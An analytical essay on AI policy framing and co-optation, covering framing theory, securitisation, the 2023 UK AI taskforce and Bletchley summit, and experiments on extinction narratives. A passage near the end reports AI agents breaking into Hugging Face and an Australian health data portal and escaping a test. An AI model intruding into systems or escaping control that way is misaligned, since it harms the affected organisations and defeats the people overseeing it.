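# How AI safety framing enters government policy and how it can be co-opted

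## What is a policy frame, and when has it been co-opted?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about its scope: some mean mainly the loss of human control over very capable systems, while others include misuse by criminals, or discrimination by software that banks and police forces already use. Until the early 2020s, AI safety was mainly the concern of researchers and a few charitable funders. In 2023 governments took it up seriously, with summits and new institutes, and officials began to use the language of the people who had argued for it.

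They press it by writing op-eds and open letters, briefing legislators, quoting a minister's speech back to the minister's own department, and coining short names for complicated proposals. Sometimes a government adopts both the words and the policy. Sometimes it adopts only the words, or uses them to justify a policy that the people who wrote them opposed. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary, most of which scholars developed while studying other subjects, such as farm policy, foreign news and strikes, long before anyone drafted an AI bill.

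### Frames

Entman's *Framing* (1993) gives the definition that suits policy best. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or some combination of these. Entman's example was American cold war news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral charge, and US support for the other side as the remedy. A frame need not include all four elements, and many sentences in a text contain none of them.

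The sentence "An advanced AI system could help an attacker shut down a power grid" names a possible harm and little else, so two writers could build on it in very different ways.

| Function | Framed as safety | Framed as security |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Developers release systems whose dangerous abilities they cannot reliably control | Hostile states and criminals could get hold of a powerful weapon |
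| Cause | Commercial haste and weak testing | An adversary's intent, and poor protection of the systems against theft |
| Judgement | The developer imposes a risk on the public | The attacker is the wrongdoer; the developer holds a national asset |
| Remedy | Independent tests before release, and a legal power to stop a release | Guarded data centres, export controls, faster work on defences |

Neither column contradicts the sentence. What moves is the developer, who is the culprit on the left and someone to protect on the right. An official who accepts the right-hand column has not denied that AI is dangerous, and may well be more frightened than the author of the left-hand one, yet has much less reason to regulate the developer. (The remedies do overlap. Tests for cyber-attack skills fit either column, which gives an advocate of testing a reason to speak the language of security.)

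As evidence that such selection can change people's minds, Entman relied on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the question described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the question described the same option as 400 deaths, 22% did. The wording alone had a large effect, but nobody in the experiment argued for the other description, whereas a minister's office hears rival descriptions every week. Entman also cautioned that readers bring their own ideas to a text, so finding a frame in it does not show that the frame influenced anyone. Most studies of AI framing count words, so the same caution applies to them.

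What a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasizes. According to Entman, American elites before the 1991 Gulf War debated whether to go to war immediately or to impose sanctions first and probably go to war later. Hardly anyone proposed negotiating. Journalists did not consider negotiation newsworthy, so the idea gained few supporters and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A government that debates only how fast to build AI and how well to guard it makes a similar omission.

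Some frames are carried by a short label, such as "AI security" or "Manhattan Project for AI". Citing the sociologist William Gamson on "affirmative action", Entman says that once such a term is in general use, a speaker who uses a different one risks seeming ignorant or not being understood. De Vreese and Lecheler point out in *Framing Theory* that scholars have not agreed on one definition of a frame. They define it more loosely than Entman does, as a central idea that gives meaning to a series of events. Entman's definition has a practical advantage because it includes the remedy, which one can look for in a budget or a statute.

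### Security as a special kind of frame

The framing in the right-hand column of the table is a form of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional political treatment. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) sets out the standard account, which comes from the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. A speaker with some authority declares that something that must survive, usually the state, faces an urgent threat to its existence. The speaker then asks an audience to accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy. Under this theory, the move succeeds if the audience agrees, whether or not the threat is real.

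Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish talk of threats from talk of risks. Officials who speak of a threat identify an enemy and want emergency powers, while those who speak of a risk describe conditions that could lead to harm and want precautions, such as monitoring or safety margins. In ordinary politics, officials trade an issue off against other goods. The researchers coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. Their code for "regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times. The risk code was more than four times as common as the adversary code, which explains some of that gap but far from all of it. Because the researchers looked for government documents that already dealt with AI as a matter of security or risk, the counts show which codes occur together but are weak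 evidence of how common security talk is across government.

They also found that the technical and scientific organisations in the sample tended to describe AI as a threat to humanity as a whole, a pattern known as macrosecuritisation. Someone who argues that AI could kill everyone, and that governments must therefore halt its development, is also making a securitising move, but on behalf of humanity rather than the state. This complicates the contrast between safety and security, since both frames can raise alarm. An audience that already believes its survival is at stake is easy to redirect, because a rival speaker can keep the alarm but present the threat as one to the nation and recommend a race instead of a halt.

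Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that the national and global versions can coexist, but that competition between states undermines the coordination a global danger requires. They would prefer governments to manage AI as a risk within ordinary policy. Anyone who expects catastrophe within a few years will answer that ordinary policy is too slow. That disagreement depends on what AI systems will be able to do, which an analysis of language cannot determine.

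### How a frame reaches a decision

Officials can overlook a well-made frame for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials suddenly take up a proposal they have ignored for a decade. He interviewed people in and around the US federal government who worked on health and transport, and described three streams that run through a government more or less independently.

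The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think need action, often because a statistic has worsened or a bridge has collapsed. The policy stream consists of proposals that civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists draft, exchange and revise. Most fail, and those that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to specialists in the field. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and campaigns by organised groups.

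Occasionally a change in the problems or the politics makes it possible to join all three, and Kingdon called that moment a policy window. It seldom lasts long. The person who joins them is a policy entrepreneur, someone who puts time, money or reputation into attaching a proposal to a problem that officials are already attending to. Entrepreneurs usually have the proposal first and wait for a problem it might fit.

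Suppose a research group has spent three years promoting a plan to license the largest AI training runs, and nobody in the ministry has read past the summary. Two weeks after an election, criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital network, and the new minister wants something to announce within the month. The group rewrites the first page of its plan to present licensing as the answer to attacks on hospitals, and leaves the other forty pages unchanged. This framing connects the plan to the attack, but the minister now wants a remedy for attacks on hospitals, and may keep the chapter on network security and drop the licences.

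Kingdon's scheme explains past policy changes better than it predicts future ones. People remember the policy windows that somebody used. A policy entrepreneur who had a good plan but never got a window leaves little record, so a collection of success stories will exaggerate what entrepreneurship achieves.

Several kinds of people compete for such moments in AI policy. Researchers supply claims about what systems can do and lend credibility to the proposals that rest on them. Think tanks turn those claims into briefings and draft clauses. Funders decide which researchers and think tanks are still operating when a window opens. Companies know the most about the systems and stand to gain or lose from the remedy. Reporters and editors choose whom to quote. Officials make the decision, but they also frame the issue themselves. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American agencies' language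 about AI tended to follow their mandates and their places in government. These roles overlap, since a researcher may work for a company, take a foundation's grant and write a newspaper column.

The advocates also disagree with one another. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos in *The Stories We Govern By*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the danger of human extinction from AI, wants an internationally coordinated halt or very strict control. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that more technology can solve every material problem, and counts regulators among the obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from communities that existing systems already harm, and asserts their right to refuse a technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps make the future look more settled than it is and so narrow the range of policies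 that seem possible, to central control in the first case, to deregulation in the second, and among some critical scholars to a belief that reform is futile. The charge of fatalism seems inconsistent with their own remark that critical scholarship favours regulation and informed the EU's AI Act. Their evidence is also limited to one manifesto per camp, and doesn't show whether any government dropped an option because of one.

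### Co-optation

Advocates can get an issue through a policy window without getting the result they wanted. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied this problem at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. The agency had powerful enemies, and it promised to work through the region's own "grass roots" institutions. Selznick drew the concept of co-optation from the agency's history. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the definition of co-optation as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

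This worked in Tennessee, but it also changed the agency's policies. The agency handed much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which were close to the better-off farmers and their lobby. These allies defended the agency, but they also led it to retreat from its policy of keeping wide strips of land around the reservoirs in public ownership, and to side with the colleges against other federal farm agencies. Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which an organisation shares real power, mostly without publicising it, with people strong enough to demand it. He contrasted it with formal co-optation, in which an organisation gives outsiders visible seats and a share of the responsibility but keeps the power.

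Co-optation therefore runs in both directions, though critics of AI policy who use the word often mean only one. A ministry that puts a well-known safety researcher on an advisory council with no budget may be practising formal co-optation. If the same ministry has no engineers of its own and lets the companies' engineers design its tests, that is closer to informal co-optation, and it puts the government's aims at risk. *Missing in Action* (2015), a reassessment of Selznick's work, stresses this second worry, that interest groups deflect an organisation from its goals. Betz saw the Tennessee case more favourably, as a way to keep an agency stable and channel popular feeling into regional development.

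Co-optation can also happen slowly. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows the American community mediation movement, whose founders in the late 1970s wanted an alternative to slow and expensive courts, with volunteers and local control. Over the next 25 years, the movement became an established institution and the courts co-opted it to varying degrees, though probably not at any single moment.

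Gamson, the sociologist whom Entman cites on labels, offered a way to sort such outcomes. For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. Giugni describes Gamson's two criteria in *The outcomes of social movements* (1994). The first is acceptance, which means that the group's opponents come to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second is new advantages, which means that the people the group speaks for gain something during the challenge or soon after it. Combining the two criteria gives four possible outcomes. The table illustrates each one with an invented group of researchers who want a law requiring independent tests before anyone releases a powerful AI system.

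| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | *Full response.* The group joins the ministry's advisory board, and parliament passes the testing law. | *Co-optation.* The group joins the board, the minister quotes its report in speeches, and testing stays voluntary. |
| **No acceptance** | *Pre-emption.* The minister calls the group alarmist and refuses to meet it, then brings in a testing law as the government's own idea. | *Collapse.* The ministry ignores the group, no law passes, and the group runs out of money. |

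Pre-emption can feel like defeat to a group that has just got what it asked for. Co-optation is more pleasant because it brings invitations, photographs and a quotation from the minister to show to funders. A group that measures its influence by access will therefore have trouble noticing that it has been co-opted for two years.

The table is a classification, not a tested theory. Giugni points out that Gamson's analysis hardly uses the four cells and mostly treats the two criteria separately. Gamson found that groups with a single demand and a centralised organisation did better. Several reanalyses with finer statistics broadly supported his emphasis on the group's own characteristics, but the sociologist Jack Goldstone, working from the same data, found that organisation and tactics made no difference and that national crises mattered instead, which is close to Kingdon's idea of a window.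 It is also hard to credit a group with a result, because if the testing law passes, somebody still has to show that it would not have passed without the group.

Gamson was writing about groups, but a government can accept a frame without working closely with the people who proposed it. In terms of Entman's four functions, the most common form of co-optation is probably that officials accept the problem, and perhaps the cause, but leave out the remedy. For example, an official can say in a speech, "We take the risk of catastrophic misuse extremely seriously," without committing to any action.

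### Three ways for a label to fail

The Argentine political theorist Ernesto Laclau argued in the 1990s that a political word gains followers by losing its particular meaning. He called the extreme case an empty signifier. In a society that has fallen into chaos, for example, people want "order" and care less about what kind. The group that persuades everyone to see its own programme as "order" then leads the rest. Laclau did not mean this as a complaint, since he thought coalitions could not form in any other way.

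An empty label, in the narrower sense, is one that no longer rules anything in or out, so opposed parties can all use it. "AI safety" is an empty label if one ministry can use it to describe both a pause in AI training and a doubling of it. Laclau had another term, the floating signifier, for a word that rival camps try to define differently. A label can be contested in this way for years without becoming empty. Advocates often empty a label themselves, and for good reasons. A vague word attracts allies whom a precise one would drive away, and few people will publicly oppose safety.

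Capture, by contrast, occurs when an organised interest controls what a label means or controls the body that applies it. For example, a law might allow only "safe" systems to go on sale and leave the definition to a committee of the four largest developers. The committee could then settle on a test that its members' products already pass and that costs a newcomer twenty million dollars. The label would have an exact meaning and would exclude many people. Detecting capture requires asking who wrote the definition, who pays the testers and who may change the rules.

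A government can also use a label against its authors' purpose without changing its meaning. Researchers warn that superintelligence, which they define as a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, would be extremely dangerous, and they ask governments to slow down. Even without any company's influence, a government could accept that warning in full and conclude that it must build superintelligence before its rivals do. The evidence of co-option is the difference between the remedy the researchers proposed and the one the government chose.

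A label can fail in more than one of these ways, and a change of wording does not by itself establish any of them. The British and US governments both took "safety" out of the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025, and since September 2026 the US executive has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind. The effect of either change depends on what officials did next. Researchers are also not entitled to decide how a government responds to their warnings. An elected government may accept a warning but prefer another remedy because it has weighed costs that the researchers left out. The researchers will be tempted to call that co-optation, even when they have simply lost the argument.

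## How does an op-ed or open letter reach government policy?

People who write op-eds and open letters about AI usually have a route to policy in mind. Newspapers report the text, an official quotes it, the government appoints the author or sets up a new body, and eventually a budget or a rule follows. In Britain in 2023, the steps came in a different order. According to the government's own papers, ministers announced the prime minister's AI taskforce in March. In April an investor published an essay urging governments to slow the race to build very powerful AI, and nine weeks later he was chairing the taskforce. By November the UK had hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the first government institute for testing advanced AI systems.

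### The essay and the taskforce

The *Financial Times* published Ian Hogarth's *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) on 13 April. Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual survey of the field, so he was criticising his own circle. He wrote that a few companies were racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a computer system that can do any task humans can and produce new scientific knowledge. He called it "God-like AI" because he thought "AGI" was too small a term for it. He argued that the companies had no oversight and did not know how to reach their goal safely. By his survey's count, fewer than 100 researchers at the main laboratories were working on alignment in 2021.

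He wanted legislators to question the heads of AI companies under oath, with independent experts to cross-examine them, and he wanted governments to use the rest of 2023 to regulate access to the most advanced chips. He also outlined an arrangement called the Island, in which researchers would work on God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, every other attempt would be illegal, and nothing could be sold until it was provably safe. He cited Cern as a precedent, an intergovernmental particle physics laboratory that does dangerous-sounding research without a profit motive.

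Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, praised the essay in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), the day after it was published. A user who reposted the essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, had heard that it was the most-read story on the newspaper's website. One commenter there complained that the term "God-like AI" gave critics an easy target, while another defended it as accurate shorthand.

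The taskforce had other origins. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the AI Council, a committee of outside experts advising ministers, sent the government a memo. According to the AI Council's *The UK foundation Models Opportunity* (2023), the memo urged rapid action to build national capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. Ministers announced a taskforce in March 2023. On 24 April, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced £100 million in funding and said a chair would be named in the summer. On 18 June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced the appointment. The two press releases describe the same body and funding in rather different terms.

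| | 24 April 2023 | 18 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | National capability in foundation models and their broad adoption | Safety research, as part of developing the models reliably |
| First work | Infrastructure and public-service procurement, with pilots within six months | Safety research in time for a global summit |
| Companies' part | Work with the taskforce on safety and reliability | Early or priority access to their models for researchers |

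In April Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had already said that the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, so that businesses would trust the systems enough to adopt them. By June the emphasis had shifted, and safety was the taskforce's main job. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a forum post, passed on a thread in which Hogarth called for recruits and wrote, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". This was an existing budget with a new description. The new description was probably the most valuable thing that advocates of AI safety won in Britain that year, because they did not have to fight the Treasury for new money.

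The June release introduced Hogarth as an entrepreneur, investor and specialist and praised his commercial experience. It did not mention his essay or its proposals for the Island, the ban on outside research and the questioning under oath. According to the release, he agreed to measures such as selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. This mattered because the essay had disclosed a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies whose systems his team would examine. The companies had promised access voluntarily, so the new chair could test only what they chose to show him.

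### A sentence made for quotation

On 30 May, between those two press releases, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a widely quoted one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories.

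In March, more than 1,000 people, including Hogarth, had signed an earlier letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Hogarth reported that some of the signatures were fake and that researchers whose work the letter cited said they disagreed with it. The Center for AI Safety verified its signatories by email or in person, and its statement asked much less of them. In Entman's terms, the statement gives a problem and a judgement of its importance, but no cause and hardly any remedy. This helps explain how three chief executives who had no intention of stopping training could sign it.

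The organisers wanted the statement to help other people speak up. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says that people find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that the statement is meant to remove the obstacle. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quickly acknowledged the concern and promised attention, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. On 5 June his adviser Matt Clifford went further, saying that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023) reports that two days later Sunak appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, while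 saying he did not want to scaremonger. At London Tech Week he spoke of risks that "some would call existential", as quoted in The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. Speaking alongside him was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had signed the statement and also advised the government.

Sunak finally read out the whole sentence on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he attributes it to hundreds of leading experts, tells listeners not to lose sleep over the risk, and notes that some experts think it will never happen. He then argues that leaders have a duty to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of a danger. His position had changed a great deal since May, and he had never had to assert the danger on his own authority.

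Advocates quote officials as deliberately as politicians do. A minister risks looking foolish by being the first to mention human extinction, but risks very little by repeating what a prime minister has said. An advocate briefing that minister can quote the prime minister as proof that serious people share the worry, and each quotation makes the next one less risky. Advocates also tend to quote selectively. Someone who wanted to alarm a ministry in another country could easily leave out Sunak's reassuring remark about losing sleep.

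Direct evidence of officials copying one another is scarcer than the theory suggests. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, recited the same sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September, six weeks before Sunak did, but Sunak cited the experts, not her. The clearest case that summer of one leader citing another's support is in the UK government's June release, which reports that President Biden thought Britain well placed to lead on AI safety. The government was using Biden's prestige to support British leadership, not the warning about extinction.

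Leaders could also quote the statement without committing to a particular policy. *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (2023) uses it to introduce the EU's AI Act, which her Commission had already proposed. Sunak's speech uses it to introduce a new institute and a refusal to "rush to regulate", because legislators cannot write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand. Both leaders proposed an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. Both also offered AI businesses access to public supercomputers a few paragraphs after warning about extinction, so they evidently thought of safety and growth as a single programme.

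### "Frontier AI" and the Bletchley summit

On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), Hogarth's first progress report, appeared the same day and gave examples of such risk: a system that writes software nearly as well as a person could make cyber-attacks worse, and one that models biology could make the threat from biological weapons worse.

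The change from "foundation model" to "frontier" altered the taskforce's purpose. "Foundation model" is a technical category that a system stays in as newer ones appear, whereas a system stops being "frontier" once enough better ones exist. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post by an AI governance practitioner, recommends "frontier" for picking out the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that governance should not stop at that subset. The label excludes the software that a bank uses to refuse loans, however much harm it does, because nobody would call it advanced.

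Later laws drew the same boundary. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, observes that frontier AI statutes define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or damage in the billions, and leave discrimination and surveillance to other rules. It approves because it thinks those harms depend more on how people use a system than on how a developer builds it. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) criticizes the metaphor itself, recalling that in American history the frontier was land for the taking, and that the idea gave people permission to exploit whatever they found there. A frontier can be dangerous, but settlers also try to reach it first, so the label suits a company that wants both to warn about its product and to sell it. Policymakers could choose another term, as the EU did. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out that the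 AI Act relies on the category "general-purpose AI", while the British summit centered on "frontier AI models".

That summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak invited China over domestic objections, and China endorsed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, counts 29 endorsements and describes the declaration as a political commitment to identify shared risks and study them together. It did not bind anyone to stop or delay anything. The results were mostly institutional. About 100 experts, chaired by Bengio, wrote the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain had proposed. The UK turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and seven other governments later founded their own. Rachovitsa considers the British institute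 the only well-resourced one. The promise about money was therefore substantial, but it came with no power to block a release.

### The people who carry texts inward

People who sign an open letter can go on to advise the government, which press coverage tends to miss. Bengio signed the extinction statement in May and was on the taskforce's advisory board by September. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, from the British technology trade association techUK, lists his colleagues on the board. They included Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend; Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and two senior national security advisers. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* records that the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction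 statement, was a partner of the taskforce within about five months of the statement, which the government was quoting.

When someone who signed an open letter works in government, a minister's speechwriter can get their ideas directly, without the letter. One phrase hints at this route. Hogarth's September report warns against letting AI companies mark "their own homework", and Sunak used the same phrase in October. It is a common British expression, so the match proves little, but a historian with access to the drafts would follow it up.

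Hogarth and Bengio were already prominent. Governments and charities run more regular channels for people who are not. A secondment lends an employee of a university or company to a ministry for a year or two. A fellowship pays someone to work on a policy problem, often inside an agency or a legislator's office. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, named its Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship after Kingdon's concept. The federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reports more than 3,700 applications to the programme.

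One of the fellows' proposals shows how this work differs from an op-ed. It starts from an existing US executive order, number 14409, which sets up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber-attacks. The order asks developers whose systems meet the threshold for a "covered frontier model" to give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. It does not publicly specify what a covered frontier model is or who may be a trusted partner. The National Security Agency helps write the tests and decides whose systems meet the threshold.

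The proposal does not criticize any of this. Under it, federally funded research centres would run the tests, because they are not paid by AI companies, and the agency would make the final decision. The government's standards institute would publish the criteria for trusted partners, since unpublished criteria could let well-connected firms capture the scheme. The proposal also names the contracts under which the centres could start work, estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million, and says that the plan serves the national priority of accelerating American innovation.

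Hogarth wanted to make most AGI research illegal, while the fellow wants an extra assessor and a published list of criteria, and is much more likely to get them. Policy entrepreneurs succeed by learning from inside the process what officials already want and narrowing their proposals to match, but the more ambitious part of a frame is lost as a result. The 3,700 applications show that many people would like to do this work, but not how often agencies take the advice. A more useful figure would be the number of recommendations that ended up in an order, a contract or a budget.

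### "Pacing the frontier" in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote and published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its title was close to that of an employees' letter from July, "Pacing the Frontier". In both titles, "frontier", a word British ministers had adopted in 2023, referred to what should be slowed down.

Amodei asked for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation among governments worldwide. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever its competitors did. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman's endorsement carries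 more weight than Musk's because it included a commitment outsiders can check by asking whether the evaluators have arrived and what they may see. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Amodei's essay gives officials more to adopt than the extinction statement does, because it names remedies. Amodei could also carry out one of them without waiting for government. But his company is already near the front, so a smaller competitor might read his proposal that the leading companies coordinate their pace less charitably than Altman did. Seventeen days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'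 AI development* (2026).

### Did the texts cause the policies?

An op-ed or open letter that precedes a policy did not necessarily cause it. Hogarth's essay did not prompt the British taskforce, because ministers had announced it before he wrote and their own advisers had asked for action before that. The essay almost certainly did not prompt the £100 million either. It appeared eleven days before the funding was announced, which is very little time to persuade a government, find the money and draft a press release. The texts could still have influenced the choice of chair and the turn towards safety between 24 April and 18 June.

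During those eight weeks, on 24 May, Sunak also met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). This was six days before the extinction statement, so the statement did not introduce the idea to Downing Street. The same three executives then signed it, which makes it hard to treat company access and the statement as rival explanations. The statement may have made public a conversation that had already taken place in private.

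ChatGPT also made AI a subject that ministers had to have a view on, which probably explains why governments paid attention in 2023 and not in 2021. It explains less well how they responded. ChatGPT reached every rich country at about the same time, yet Britain built a testing institute and declined to legislate, while the EU carried on with a statute. The extinction statement doesn't explain this difference any better, since both governments quoted it. National habits and existing plans explain more of it.

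Other records would give better evidence of the texts' influence than the order of dates does. Dated drafts of the taskforce's terms of reference would show whether civil servants wrote safety into them before or after 30 May. The shortlist for the chair, with the reasons for each name, would show whether the essay helped Hogarth get the job or whether ministers wanted an investor and the one they chose happened to be worried about AI. Minutes of the May meeting would show who raised existential risk. A comparison with a government that had read the same texts but had no contact with AI companies would help to separate the effect of the texts' arguments from the effect of the companies' access. Without such records, a reasonable estimate is that the texts supplied Britain with a vocabulary, a sentence to quote and some of the people involved, but that the taskforce would have existed anyway.

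The essay's influence is harder to judge in the 2026 case because the events around it drew much more attention. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which tests AI systems, dated the attack to July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists calls that attack the most emblematic event of the summer. It also mentions an OpenAI agent that got into the data portal of Australia's public health system, and a bipartisan US bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems. The incidents could have led to the essay, its endorsements and the official response, in which case the essay would look influential without having changed anything.

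The remedies a government chooses may show whether it is reacting to the agents that escaped from a test or following Amodei's essay. A government reacting to the escape would probably demand better isolation, prompt incident reports and a power to shut systems down, while one following Amodei would ask for evaluators inside the companies and an agreed pace. The accord's outside auditors look more like Amodei's proposal, but auditors are an old idea, and the companies that signed could have proposed them without the essay. The most useful evidence would be a draft of the accord from before 12 September. If it already included the auditors, Amodei was describing a policy that was already being drafted.

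## Do frames change what voters and lawmakers think about AI risk?

Drafts and minutes rarely become public, so researchers have turned to experiments to test whether framing works. They send different messages to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their responses. They can't assign budgets or votes at random, so they record something easier to observe, such as a click, a rating on a scale or a signature. How much researchers can learn about policy from an experiment depends on how far that measure is from a decision.

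### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, the political scientists Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of about 7,300 US state legislators. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that each email contained a story, expert information, or, as a control, plain background on the think tank, and framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The Schiffs then counted how many times the links were clicked and how many people registered for and attended a webinar for legislators.

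Offices that received expert information engaged 28% more than the control group, and those that received a story engaged 34% more. (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, a later account for general readers (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), puts the increase for stories at 30%.) The Schiffs conclude that stories work about as well as expertise, which surprised them in such a technical field. The percentages are relative increases, so if 30 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, a 34% increase would bring that to about 40.

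The control email linked only to the think tank's website, so part of the gain may have come from offering busy people something specific to read. Legislators' engagement did not differ detectably between the ethics and economics frames, whatever their party. The experiment therefore supports sending legislators a story or a fact sheet, but gives no reason to prefer either frame. It didn't test an extinction frame, and its emails on competition only loosely resemble the later argument that alignment gives a country a competitive advantage. The result may also no longer hold. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and asks whether that will last.

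Clicks on a fact sheet are weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. An aide may have clicked, and an office may open a fact sheet to argue against it. Better-staffed legislatures responded more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI law, so engagement partly reflects spare time and unfamiliarity with the subject. Other political scientists have measured something closer to a vote. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes experiments in a Southern state legislature, on subjects other than AI, in which he randomly provided information about a bill and checked whether legislators' positions on it changed.

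### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics of the extinction frame often say that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography, and that this suits AI companies. The Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments in 2024. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports on 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ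 between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was "within the next ten years", and how significant its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The change was modest, and Hoes and Gilardi measured it right after participants read the headlines.

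Reading headlines about extinction mostly didn't reduce people's concern about immediate harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, where these headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop, and its participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

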